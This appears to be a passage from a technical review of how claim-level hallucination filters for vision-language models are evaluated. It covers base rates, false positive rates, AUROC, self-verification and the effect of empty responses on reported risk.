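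The random filter's results do have a use, since they reveal the base rate. Random removal takes hallucinated and supported claims at the same rate, so apart from chance its precision equals h. Putting h into the formula for F1 and solving gives

h = F1 × TPR ÷ (2 × TPR − F1).

For LLaVA-1.5, this is 0.158 × 0.104 ÷ (0.208 − 0.158) = 0.329. The table shows the same calculation for all four models. TPR and the F1 in the fourth column are published figures, and the rest are calculated. The ranges in brackets allow for the rounding of the published figures to three decimals.

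| Model | Base rate h | TPR | ConfLVLM's F1 | F1 if everything is removed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.33 | 0.953 | 0.504 | 0.49 (0.48–0.51) | 89% (86–94%) |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.25 | 0.945 | 0.401 | 0.40 (0.39–0.41) | 93% (89–96%) |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.16 | 0.936 | 0.269 | 0.27 (0.27–0.27) | 93% (90–95%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.05 | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.10 (0.10–0.10) | 84% (82–85%) |

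All four published F1 values are within rounding error of the F1 obtained by removing every claim. Li and colleagues say GPT-4o-mini's F1 is low because its small proportion of hallucinated claims makes them harder to identify. That proportion does explain the difference between models, but it also explains nearly all of the F1 values themselves, which would be much the same if the score carried no information.

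### How many supported claims ConfLVLM removed

The last column of the table shows the cost that TPR and F1 leave out. Li and colleagues do not report the false positive rate, but it follows from the base rate, TPR and precision P. The removed claims consist of h × TPR hallucinated ones and (1 − h) × FPR supported ones, as shares of all claims. Rearranging the definition of precision gives

FPR = TPR × (1 − P)/P × h/(1 − h).

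ConfLVLM filters claims using a score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. On LLaVA-1.5, it removed 95% of the hallucinated claims and about 89% of the supported ones. The second figure is the false positive rate, calculated from the precision of 0.343 that Atabuzzaman and colleagues report: 0.953 × 0.657/0.343 × 0.3286/0.6714 = 0.893.

Besides rounding, chance affects the random filter's precision, and the formula for a single set of claims doesn't exactly fit results that Li and colleagues average over 50 splits of the data. The calculated 91% falls within the 0.6 to 1.0 axis range of their plot of the share of claims filtered from LLaVA-1.5's answers, but this is a weak check. The preprint and the EMNLP conference version give the same TPR and F1 values, so the calculation is the same for both.

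Li and colleagues also tried looser error limits, which allow a better check. They report TPR and F1 at four settings of α and λ, which yield four pairs of false and true positive rates for each model. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, and the AUROC is the area under it. Joining the recovered points with straight lines gives areas of 0.60 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.53 for Phi-3.5-vision and 0.51 for Llama-3.2 (calculated). Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.631, 0.523 and 0.519 for the same score directly from the claims. The close match supports the recovered base rates and false positive rates.

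#### A comparison that an empty answer would win

Li and colleagues also compared ConfLVLM with other ways of catching hallucinations on 100 photographs. The other methods included Woodpecker, which checks the text against objects that a detector finds in the image, and Chain-of-Verification, which asks the model to verify its own claims one by one. Two others compare the model's normal predictions with those it makes from a distorted image or an altered instruction. Atabuzzaman and colleagues copied these results and added their own.

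| Method | TPR | Responses with no hallucinated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 59.1% | 41% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37.0% | 23% |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding (first setting) | 35.5% | 20% |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding (first setting) | 41.1% | 26% |
| ConfLVLM | 95.3% | 90% |
| IntroConformal | 97.4% | 91% |
| Removing every claim (by definition) | 100% | 100% |

Both columns improve when a method removes more claims, and neither measures how many supported claims are lost. Woodpecker's low true positive rate could reflect poor discrimination or a more permissive decision, since it has no adjustable threshold. Distinguishing the two would require each method's false positive rate.

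### IntroConformal's claim-level results

Atabuzzaman and colleagues report TPR, precision and F1 for four scores. The first, CLIP, uses ConfLVLM's calibration. The other three are token probability, which averages the probabilities of the words in a claim; layer stability, which compares the model's internal representations of a claim at different depths; and verification probability. Each cell below gives the three metrics in that order.

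| Task and model | CLIP (ConfLVLM) | Token probability | Layer stability | Verification probability | Highest possible F1 for removing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.953 / 0.343 / 0.504 | 0.981 / 0.354 / 0.520 | 0.981 / 0.366 / 0.533 | 0.974 / 0.414 / 0.581 | 0.53 |
| Everyday scenes, Phi-3.5 | 0.945 / 0.254 / 0.401 | 0.947 / 0.263 / 0.412 | 0.969 / 0.269 / 0.421 | 0.951 / 0.295 / 0.450 | 0.43 |
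| Everyday scenes, Llama-3.2 | 0.936 / 0.157 / 0.269 | 0.973 / 0.154 / 0.266 | 0.967 / 0.151 / 0.262 | 0.940 / 0.180 / 0.302 | 0.27 |
| Everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.959 / 0.142 / 0.247 | 0.971 / 0.139 / 0.243 | 0.959 / 0.135 / 0.237 | 0.852 / 0.194 / 0.316 | 0.25 |
| Everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL | 0.943 / 0.081 / 0.150 | 0.974 / 0.086 / 0.158 | 0.961 / 0.079 / 0.146 | 0.794 / 0.116 / 0.202 | 0.15 |
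| Birds, cars and dogs, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.990 / 0.412 / 0.582 | 0.992 / 0.391 / 0.561 | 0.984 / 0.383 / 0.551 | 0.997 / 0.398 / 0.569 | 0.56 |
| Birds, cars and dogs, Phi-3.5 | 0.959 / 0.296 / 0.453 | 0.991 / 0.296 / 0.456 | 0.989 / 0.291 / 0.450 | 0.961 / 0.346 / 0.508 | 0.45 |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.976 / 0.437 / 0.604 | 0.985 / 0.431 / 0.599 | 0.996 / 0.434 / 0.605 | 0.978 / 0.462 / 0.627 | 0.61 |
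| Invoices, Phi-3.5 | 0.970 / 0.239 / 0.384 | 0.987 / 0.239 / 0.385 | 0.990 / 0.243 / 0.390 | 0.995 / 0.252 / 0.402 | 0.39 |

The last column is calculated, and it needs no random baseline. A filter cannot remove more than 100% of the supported claims, so a published pair of TPR and precision sets an upper limit on the base rate:

h ≤ P ÷ (P + TPR × (1 − P)).

The column gives the lowest such limit in each row, converted to the F1 of a filter that removes everything. It leaves out the CLIP results for LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2 on everyday scenes, because those match Li and colleagues' averages over 50 splits, while the other results appear to come from one set of 100 test images.

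Verification probability exceeds the limit by more than 0.01 in all nine settings. The other three scores do so in one of 27 cases, when CLIP scores LLaVA-1.5's captions of birds, cars and dogs. Some of the remaining results may be better than removing everything, because the true base rate can be lower than the limit, but their F1 values give little evidence of this.

F1 understates the gain from verification probability on LLaVA-1.5's scene descriptions. The score rises only from 0.504 to 0.581, but the false positive rate falls from about 89% to about 67%, given the base rate of 0.33 recovered from ConfLVLM's data. Because of rounding, the 67% figure could be anywhere from 65% to 71%. It also assumes that the 100 test images have the same base rate as the larger data set. If their base rate were 0.36, the highest that the published results permit, the figure would be 77%.

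Even on these figures, the better filter removes about two thirds of the supported claims. The same calculation gives about 76% for Phi-3.5-vision and 79% for Llama-3.2.

When two filters are applied to the same claims, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of supported claims they remove, regardless of the base rate. By this calculation, the filter using verification probability removed about 43% fewer supported claims than the one using CLIP for Qwen3-VL, but its TPR was also lower (0.794 versus 0.943). On LLaVA-1.5's captions of birds, cars and dogs, it removed about 7% more supported claims. These ratios compare whole systems rather than scores alone, because ConfLVLM and IntroConformal also calibrate their thresholds differently.

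### What AUROC adds

AUROC compares scores without choosing a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of a supported and a hallucinated claim in which the supported one scores higher, with ties counting as half. If a test contained twice as many hallucinated claims of the same kind, AUROC would stay the same, because the number of pairs and the number in the right order would both double. The precision and F1 of a fixed filter that flags hallucinated claims would rise.

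A filter that removes every claim also gains nothing on this measure. If it gives all claims the same score, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues report AUROC, the difference between the average scores of supported and hallucinated claims, and a *p*-value for that difference. The *p*-value tests only whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain, and with thousands of claims, even a negligible difference can be statistically significant. Layer stability on LLaVA-1.5's scene descriptions has a *p*-value of 3.1 × 10⁻⁹, but its AUROC is only 0.556. The difference in averages is also hard to compare between scores, because each score has its own scale.

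#### Thresholds that nobody would use

The main weakness of AUROC is that it averages over all thresholds, including ones that leave far too many errors or remove almost every claim.

Score A places 90% of the hallucinated claims below every supported claim and the other 10% above every supported claim. Score B places 80% of the supported claims above every hallucinated claim and mixes the other 20% randomly with the hallucinated ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. A filter using A has to remove all the supported claims to catch 95% of the hallucinated ones, because 10% of the hallucinated claims score above every supported claim. A filter using B removes only 19% of the supported claims to catch the same share.

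Score A's errors resemble those of a VLM that is confidently wrong about a few objects, and they matter most when the error limit is strict. Partial AUROC measures performance only in the relevant part of the ROC curve, which for claim filters could be where TPR is at least 0.95. Averaged over that range, score A keeps none of the supported claims and score B keeps about 80% (arithmetic). The choice of range can change which score looks better, so researchers should choose it before they compare scores.

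#### Different kinds of claim in one average

A pooled AUROC can also hide failures on some kinds of claim. Xu and colleagues tested a score that measures how much a claim's likelihood drops without the image. They found that it works for claims about whether an object exists, but its AUROC is only 0.57 for claims about spatial relations. Removing the image makes "A is left of B" and "A is right of B" less likely by the same amount. Comparing the original image with its mirror image, which swaps left and right, raised the AUROC to 0.77.

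Pooling can even create the appearance of discrimination. Suppose a test has 100 claims about objects, of which 90 are supported, and 100 claims about counts, of which 10 are supported. A score ranks every object claim above every count claim but ranks claims randomly within each kind. Its AUROC is 0.90 on the pooled claims but only 0.50 within each kind. Such a score could still help a filter remove unsupported claims, because most count claims are unsupported, but it couldn't be used to separate supported counts from unsupported ones.

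#### Errors in the labels

All of these measures treat the annotator's labels as correct. For the bird, car, dog and invoice data, GPT-5.4 labelled the claims, and one person checked 372 of the labels and agreed with 86.0%. If that person was always right and the disagreements were spread evenly over both labels and unrelated to the scores, a perfect score would have an AUROC of only about 0.86 against GPT-5.4's labels (calculated from the agreement rate). A measured AUROC of 0.77 would then understate how well a score separates supported claims from hallucinated ones. Errors that the annotator and the scoring model share can instead make a score look better than it is.

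### Precision–recall and risk–retention curves

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (TPR) over all thresholds. A random score gives a horizontal line at the base rate, so a reader can see how far a method rises above chance. With "hallucinated" as the positive class, the curve describes the removed claims. It describes the text that the user receives if "supported" is the positive class instead. Precision is then the share of asserted claims that are supported, and recall is the share of all supported claims that are kept.

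A risk–retention curve plots selective risk, the hallucinated share of the asserted claims, against retention. When the filter removes nothing, the risk equals the base rate h. With a random score, the risk stays at h however many claims the filter removes. A perfect score would bring the risk to zero as soon as the filter had removed a share h of the claims.

Both quantities follow from the recovered rates:

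retention = h × (1 − TPR) + (1 − h) × (1 − FPR)

selective risk = h × (1 − TPR) ÷ retention.

The next table gives several points for LLaVA-1.5's scene descriptions. Only the TPR column is published, and the other three are calculated with h = 0.33.

| Filter | TPR | FPR | Retention | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| CLIP, α = 0.3, λ = 2 | 63.7% | 45% | 49% | 24% |
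| CLIP, α = 0.3, λ = 0 | 83.6% | 73% | 24% | 23% |
| CLIP, α = 0.1, λ = 2 | 88.6% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| CLIP, α = 0.1, λ = 0 | 95.3% | 89% | 9% | 18% |
| Verification probability | 97.4% | 67% | 23% | 4% |

With CLIP, the filter removes nine tenths of the claims, and about one in six of the remaining claims is still hallucinated (13% to 28%, allowing for rounding). This error rate is compatible with ConfLVLM's guarantee because about 90% of *responses* contain no error, and many of those responses are empty.

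The scores differ far more clearly in selective risk at a retention of about 23% than in F1. The risk is about 23% with CLIP and 4% with verification probability. At the highest base rate that IntroConformal's results allow, verification probability would have a retention of 16% and a risk of 6%, still well below CLIP's risk at any of its four settings.

Retention also needs a precise definition. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), a paper on filtering text-only answers, calculates the share of claims kept in each response and averages those shares. If a filter keeps both claims in a short answer and removes all 18 in a long one, that average is 50%, but only 10% of all the claims are kept. Both measures count supported and hallucinated claims alike, so keeping more hallucinated claims raises retention.

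Counting claims does not show whether an answer is still useful. A filter could keep "the image is a photograph" and remove the one detail the user asked about. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studies filters for models that answer from retrieved documents. It proposes measures of usefulness, including the share of non-empty outputs and "sufficient correctness", which records whether the output contains enough correct information to infer the answer to the query. Sufficient correctness works for questions with a known answer, but for an open request to describe a photograph, someone would first have to decide which details matter.

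### The minimum a paper should report

A reader needs only a few figures to distinguish a good score from heavy removal:

- The number of supported and hallucinated claims in the test set, and how many of each the filter removed. These four counts give the base rate, TPR, FPR, precision, F1, retention and selective risk.
- The same results for a random filter that removes an equal share of claims, and the F1 for removing everything.
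- A risk–retention curve with the chosen threshold marked on it.
- AUROC for each kind of claim, with partial AUROC if the error limit is strict. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole images, because claims about one image are not independent.
- The share of empty responses, and the error rate among the responses that are not empty.
- The agreement between the annotator's labels and human judgments, separately for supported and hallucinated claims.

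## Which signals separate supported claims from hallucinated ones?

Researchers have tried many scores, from a separate model's rating of how well a claim matches the image to the VLM's own answer when asked about the claim. Asking the VLM has worked best so far on free-form descriptions. Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared four scores across nine combinations of task and model, and verification probability, the Yes/No score from the pizza example, had the highest AUROC in all nine. But the results depend heavily on the kind of claim, and a model that misreads an image often gives the same wrong answer when it checks.

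### How each score works

CLIP, which Li and colleagues used for photographs, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and training on captioned images has pulled the vectors of matching pairs together. If u is the image's vector and v the claim's vector, each with length 1, the score is

s = u · v,

which is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. For chest X-rays, Li and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, and for invoices they used LayoutLMv3, a model of text and page layout. A similarity score can detect an object that doesn't fit the scene. It is less suited to details, because one vector has to represent the whole image and "two cats" reads much like "three cats".

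Token log-probability measures how readily the VLM itself would write the claim. For a claim with tokens c₁ to cₘ and an image x, the average is

ℓ(x) = (1/m) × [log p(c₁ | x) + … + log p(cₘ | x, c₁, …, cₘ₋₁)],

where every term also depends on the prompt. A low value can mean that the image contradicts the claim, but it can also mean that the claim contains a rare word. A true claim about an unusual object may therefore score below a false claim about a common one.

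Subtracting the log-probability without the image corrects for this:

s = ℓ(x) − ℓ(no image).

A rare word lowers a claim's log-probability both with and without the image, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels its effect. For the value without the image, Li and colleagues leave the image out of the prompt, while Xu and colleagues replace it with a black one. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a true claim about an object lost 1.6 in average log-probability when they removed the image and 1.4 when they blacked out only the object. For 67% of 800 true claims, hiding the object lowered the log-probability more than hiding an unrelated area of the same size. For the other third, the score did not depend mainly on the object described.

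Layer stability measures how similar a claim's internal representations stay across the model's later layers. A VLM passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the vector that represents the token. Atabuzzaman and colleagues average a token's vectors over the last four layers and, separately, over the eight layers before them. They compute the cosine similarity between the two averages, then average it over the claim's tokens to get the score. The method builds on earlier findings that representations of false statements shift more in the final layers.

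Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared an earlier range of layers with the final quarter. The earlier range gave a higher AUROC on Phi-3.5's invoice claims (0.628 versus 0.530), but it gave only 0.471 on LLaVA-1.5's captions of birds, cars and dogs, where hallucinated claims tended to score higher than supported ones. They chose the final quarter because its results were more consistent.

Verification probability requires the model only to answer "Yes" or "No" to the claim, as in the pizza example, not generate it, so the rarity of the claim's wording should matter less. The score takes one extra pass through the model per claim and needs the output probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

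### Results on free-form descriptions

Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured these AUROCs on their calibration sets of 400 images per task.

| Task and model | CLIP | Token probability | Layer stability | Verification probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.819 |
| Everyday scenes, Phi-3.5 | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.763 |
| Everyday scenes, Llama-3.2 | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.716 |
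| Everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.527 | 0.739 |
| Everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL | 0.516 | 0.605 | 0.566 | 0.699 |
| Birds, cars and dogs, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.536 | 0.765 |
| Birds, cars and dogs, Phi-3.5 | 0.536 | 0.583 | 0.530 | 0.770 |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.493 | 0.575 | 0.728 |
| Invoices, Phi-3.5 | 0.597 | 0.537 | 0.530 | 0.677 |

Two AUROC values are below 0.5. The paper describes both scores as inversely related to factuality in those settings, but the evidence for this is weak. For layer stability on Llama-3.2, the difference between the average scores of supported and hallucinated claims has a *p*-value of 0.35, so it could easily be chance. For token probability on LLaVA-1.5's invoices, the difference is statistically significant, but the AUROC of 0.493 is too close to 0.5 to be useful for filtering.

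On everyday scenes, verification probability puts about 18% of supported–hallucinated pairs in the wrong order for LLaVA-1.5 and 30% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL makes far fewer errors, but that alone should not lower the AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate. Plausibly, better models no longer make the mistakes that are easiest to catch, and their remaining hallucinations are ones where the model misreads the image even when asked about it directly. Five models that differ in many other ways are too few to settle this.

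### Why likelihood does better on some tests

Xu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.808 for plain token log-probability on LLaVA-1.5, compared with the 0.611 in the table for a related score on the same model. The two sets of claims were very different. Xu and colleagues also used equal numbers of true and false claims, but a different base rate can't explain the gap.

Xu and colleagues use only claims that an object is present, in the form "there is a kite". Free-form claims vary in length and vocabulary, which changes their probability for reasons unrelated to the image. They also include counts, attributes and relations, which are harder to check.

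The false claims also came from different sources. Xu and colleagues picked objects that were absent from the photograph, many of which a model would never have mentioned. Hallucinated claims in a model's own description had a high enough probability for the model to generate them, so a score based on probability is less likely to catch them. Results on POPE, a standard test of whether models recognise absent objects, support this explanation. For LLaVA-1.5, the image-removal score had an AUROC of 0.82 when the absent objects were random, 0.77 when they were common, and 0.73 when they often appear alongside objects in the picture. The score's AUROC was 0.769 on objects that LLaVA-1.5 had mentioned in its own captions, compared with 0.838 on the constructed claims.

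Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide an intermediate case in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They scored only object words, but took them from captions the models had written. Token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.724 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which the other two papers also used.

The calculations differ too. Xu and colleagues score the claim as an answer to the question "What is in this image?", whereas Atabuzzaman and colleagues score it as a statement inside the verification prompt. The averages Atabuzzaman and colleagues report are positive, so they appear to average probabilities, not log-probabilities. Neither paper isolates how much these differences contribute to the gap.

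When Xu and colleagues applied several scores to the same 360 claims about objects, the results were close:

- CLIP similarity: 0.785
- Token log-probability with the image: 0.795
- Token log-probability minus its value without an image: 0.769
- Token log-probability minus its value with a black image: 0.807

With 360 claims, each AUROC has a calculated standard error of roughly 0.02, assuming equal numbers of true and false claims, so the order of the scores may partly reflect chance. AUROC varied more with the kind of claim than with the choice among these scores. CLIP reached 0.785 on these simple claims but 0.631 on LLaVA-1.5's free-form descriptions.

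### Left, right and the mirror test

Image removal cannot separate left from right, because it lowers the likelihood of both directions alike. Xu and colleagues tested 996 left/right claims, half of them with the direction swapped. Plain log-probability had an AUROC of 0.567, and subtracting the log-probability computed with a black image raised it only to 0.574. On Qwen3-VL, the black-image score was at chance (0.50).

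They then compared the original with its mirror image:

s = ℓ(image) − ℓ(mirror image).

Mirroring the image reverses whether a left/right claim is true, so s should be positive for true claims and negative for false ones. Both versions show the same objects, so the evidence that the objects exist cancels out, leaving mainly the evidence about direction. The AUROC rose to 0.765.

The signal is small. In one example, the correct claim scored +0.14 and the swapped claim −0.14, compared with a drop of 1.6 for a claim about an object when Xu and colleagues removed the image. The signal's small size may be why the black-image score doesn't detect it. That score also measures how clearly the objects are visible, which varies between photographs and can outweigh a difference this small.

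Xu and colleagues give two conditions for a valid intervention, meaning a change to the image that can test a claim:

- It must reverse the truth of the claim.
- The changed image must still resemble the images that the model normally receives.

Turning an image upside down meets the first condition for claims about "above" and "below", but the AUROC was 0.50. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the second condition, since upside-down scenes are rare. Their result does not rule out that the model could not tell above from below even in upright images. The second condition also limits the mirror test, which would probably fail on an invoice or a road sign because mirrored writing is unusual.

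The mirror test has a narrow range. The test claims used the two largest objects in each photograph, whose centres were more than a quarter of the image's width apart, so closer or smaller objects may be harder. A filter using the test would also have to recognise which claims are about left and right. For counts, relative sizes, colours and which object has which colour, Xu and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, and none of the interventions they tried helped.

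Atabuzzaman and colleagues do not report the AUROC of verification probability separately for each kind of claim, so the pooled figure could hide the same weakness. Wang and colleagues' yes/no tests give reason to suspect that it does, because one model accepted most of the false counts and false relations.

### External and internal scores

Li and colleagues concluded that small external models often separate supported claims from hallucinated ones better than the VLM that wrote them. They compared scores by how much the filter removed at the same guarantee level. For LLaVA-1.5's scene descriptions, filtering with CLIP scores removed fewer claims and left fewer empty responses than filtering with any score based on token probabilities. The advantage was weaker or absent for the other three VLMs, and Li and colleagues attribute this to those models' longer, more detailed claims.

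Specialised models did better in their own fields. BiomedCLIP removed the fewest claims from the output of MAIRA-2, a radiology model. On invoice descriptions by LLaVA-NeXT, LayoutLMv3 kept about 10% more content than the token scores at a guarantee level of 60%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models trained to match text with images are easier to optimise than large models trained to write.

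Atabuzzaman and colleagues argue for the opposite approach, using signals from the VLM itself. The two sets of results are compatible, because Li and colleagues based all their internal scores on token probabilities and did not ask the VLM whether a claim was true. In Atabuzzaman and colleagues' table, verification probability beats both CLIP and token probability. CLIP also beats token probability for LLaVA-1.5's scenes, but it loses that advantage with the other models.

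LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP as its visual encoder, so when CLIP outperformed LLaVA-1.5's token probabilities, Li and colleagues took this as a sign of deficiencies in the training that connects the encoder to the language model. But on the same kind of descriptions, asking LLaVA-1.5 directly gave an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.631 for CLIP. Much of the relevant information evidently reaches the language model, and asking directly recovers it better than sentence probabilities do.

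The case against external models is weaker outside everyday photographs. For invoices, Atabuzzaman and colleagues used CLIP as the external baseline, although Li and colleagues had used LayoutLMv3 for that task. CLIP had AUROCs of 0.631 and 0.597, compared with 0.728 and 0.677 for verification probability, but these results don't show how well a specialised document model would have done. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also didn't test radiology reports, so the comparison with BiomedCLIP remains open.

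### Does a model repeat its mistake when it checks?

Verification probability comes from the same model that made the error. A direct question may correct an error that came from word patterns during writing, but if the model misread the image, it may misread it again.

In an example from *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model mentioned a clock that was not in the picture but answered "No" when asked whether there was one. Asking about each hallucinated object in this way reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the hallucinated share of all mentioned objects from 14.3% to 9.3%. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* reports a manual check of 100 short questions for each of two LLaVA models. When a model's answer contradicted its caption, the caption was usually wrong.

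These results show that a "No" is informative, but they provide less evidence about a "Yes". If the self-check in *Online Self-Calibration* deleted only the objects that the model denied, the model still accepted about 61% of the hallucinated objects (calculated from the fall from 14.3% to 9.3%). The questions covered only hallucinated objects, so the result also doesn't show how many real objects the model would have denied.

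Evidence from medicine is more discouraging. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six open VLMs answer questions about medical images from five datasets and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. They also judged one another's wrong answers with the source hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

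Jin and colleagues tested two possible explanations for why the models accepted wrong answers. To test whether the models were ignoring the image, the researchers replaced it with a similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted about 66% of the answers they had wrongly accepted and 70% of those they had correctly accepted, so dependence on the image barely distinguished the two groups. To test whether the models were just agreeing with a proposed answer, the researchers hid that answer and asked the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the model gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it.

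MirageCheck asks the model a narrower question, which helped somewhat. The model answers again without seeing its first answer, and the difference between the two answers defines a small visual check. The model then makes that observation without seeing either answer, and the method checks which answer the recorded observation supports. A preliminary version of this check caught 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but also lost 12.1% of the correct ones. The full method reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best baseline that judged without seeing the answer. It returns a verdict, not a graded score, so a claim filter could not adjust its strictness by moving a threshold.

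Medical images may be especially hard. Jin and colleagues tested five VLMs on sampled benchmarks and found false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical questions than for general ones.

Because the verification score is graded, it can be useful even when a model rates most of its errors as probably true. In all nine of Atabuzzaman and colleagues' settings, hallucinated claims had an average verification probability above 0.5, ranging from 0.58 to 0.77, so a filter that took the more probable answer would probably let many of them through. Supported claims averaged between 0.82 and 0.93, so a high threshold can still separate many of the two. But a threshold high enough to remove a hallucinated claim with a "Yes" probability of 0.99 would also remove nearly every supported claim.

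### Newer detectors and the position of a word

Other detectors use signals the model produces while it writes, so they need no second question. Chen and colleagues tested seven of these detectors on captions that six open VLMs wrote for 5,000 photographs. They scored object words, not full claims, and compared every detector with a simple baseline based on how far into the caption the word first appears. Hallucinations are more common later in a caption, so a later position counts as more suspicious.

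| Signal | Average AUROC over six VLMs |
|---|---|
| Attention from the word to the image | 0.813 |
| Attention from the word to earlier caption text | 0.812 |
| Position divided by caption length (baseline) | 0.805 |
| Position alone (baseline) | 0.797 |
| Similarity to the prompt and to parts of the image | 0.795 |
| How well image representations alone predict the word | 0.762 |
| Similarity to parts of the image | 0.732 |
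| Spread of the next-word probabilities (entropy) | 0.719 |
| Token log-probability | 0.703 |

Attention weights determine how much each earlier part of the input contributes to the next word. The two attention scores are barely better than a baseline that uses neither the image nor the meaning of the caption. For both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, position divided by caption length beat all seven detectors.

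To test whether the detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and scored the object again. They also replaced those sentences with neutral text, which removes their content but changes the object's position much less. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, position accounted for about 98% of the fall in the suspicion score based on attention to earlier text, and 93% of the fall in the score based on attention to the image. When a prompt made hallucinations appear earlier, the detectors that relied on position performed close to chance.

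CLIP and verification probability cannot use this shortcut, because both are computed on one claim at a time, outside its original caption. Position could be a useful baseline for claim filters, since it takes almost no computation. Neither Li and colleagues nor Atabuzzaman and colleagues report it. Combining signals may also help. When Chen and colleagues added weaker scores based on output probabilities to a group of stronger detectors, the area under the precision–recall curve rose by a relative 7.6%.

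### Calibrated confidence

Other work tries to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained VLMs to state separate confidences for what they see and for how they reason from it. Because no human labels were available for the visual part, the training signal combined how much the model's predictions change when the image is altered with how concentrated its next-word probabilities are. The first measure is related to the image-removal score. Xiao and colleagues report better calibration and accuracy on thirteen benchmarks.

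Better calibration does not guarantee better discrimination. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Xiao and colleagues also trained on the correctness of whole answers, so their method still needs to be tested for filtering claims within a description.

In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared 18 VLMs on multiple-choice questions. For most models, they used the probabilities of the answer letters to build conformal prediction sets meant to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. Larger models generally had smaller sets. InternVL3's sets, for example, averaged 4.6 options with 1 billion parameters and 3.7 with 8 billion. Sets were much larger for mathematical problems than for school science questions with supporting pictures.

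Azad and colleagues conclude that models with more knowledge are also better at recognising its limits. But set size reflects accuracy as well as that ability, and InternVL3's accuracy rose from 40.0% to 56.8% over the same range. A more accurate model can have smaller sets even if its confidence is no better at picking out its remaining errors. On everyday scenes, verification probability was worst at picking out the errors of Qwen3-VL, which made the fewest errors of the five models.

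## How much correct content does a guarantee cost?

Filters remove some correct content in order to meet a guarantee. A filter that returns nothing satisfies every guarantee described so far, because ConfLVLM and IntroConformal assign zero loss to an empty response, and a BCEA filter that asserts nothing has no selective risk.

### Why an empty response counts as error-free

Li and colleagues justify the zero-loss rule by their focus on factuality rather than omissions, but the guarantee also depends on the rule mathematically. Suppose the highest-scoring claim in a response is hallucinated. With a tolerance of zero, a threshold is safe for that response only if it removes every claim. If an empty response counted as an error, no threshold would be safe for it, and if more than 10% of images produced such responses, no threshold could meet a 90% guarantee. ConfLVLM can offer any guarantee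 level with any score only because it never counts an empty response as an error.

Omissions matter most in the radiology study. GPT-4o labelled each claim by checking whether the radiologist's report entails it, but nobody checked whether the filtered text left out findings from that report. Suppose a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid around both lungs, and the model's draft mentions both. If the filter removes those two claims and keeps "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung), the loss is zero, but a doctor may take the omission of fluid as evidence that there is none.

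Filtering usually removed a large share of the claims in the study by Li and colleagues. Their plots for the radiology model MAIRA-2 with no tolerance for error cover guarantee levels from about 60% to 90%. The range of the plots implies that filtering removed more than 85% of the claims at all of these levels, whichever score was used. Li and colleagues list omission as a topic for future research.

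### How empty responses dilute the reported risk

Let e be the share of responses that are empty. They contribute zero to the average, so

reported risk = (1 − e) × risk among non-empty responses.

Dividing the reported risk by 1 − e, the fraction of non-empty responses, gives the risk among responses that contain text. On LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of everyday scenes, Atabuzzaman and colleagues report a risk of 0.102 for ConfLVLM, with 57% of responses empty. Among the other 43%, the risk is 0.102/0.43, or about 0.24. IntroConformal with verification probability has a reported risk of 0.054 with 25% of responses empty, so its risk among non-empty responses is about 0.07.

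These two results can't be compared directly because they define risk differently. The 0.102 matches a figure in Li and colleagues for the share of responses with at least one error, whereas the 0.054 is the average hallucinated share per response. In the earlier comparison, 90% of ConfLVLM's responses and 91% of IntroConformal's contained no hallucinated claim, but those figures include empty responses. Among non-empty responses, about 23% of ConfLVLM's contained an error, compared with 12% of IntroConformal's (calculated).

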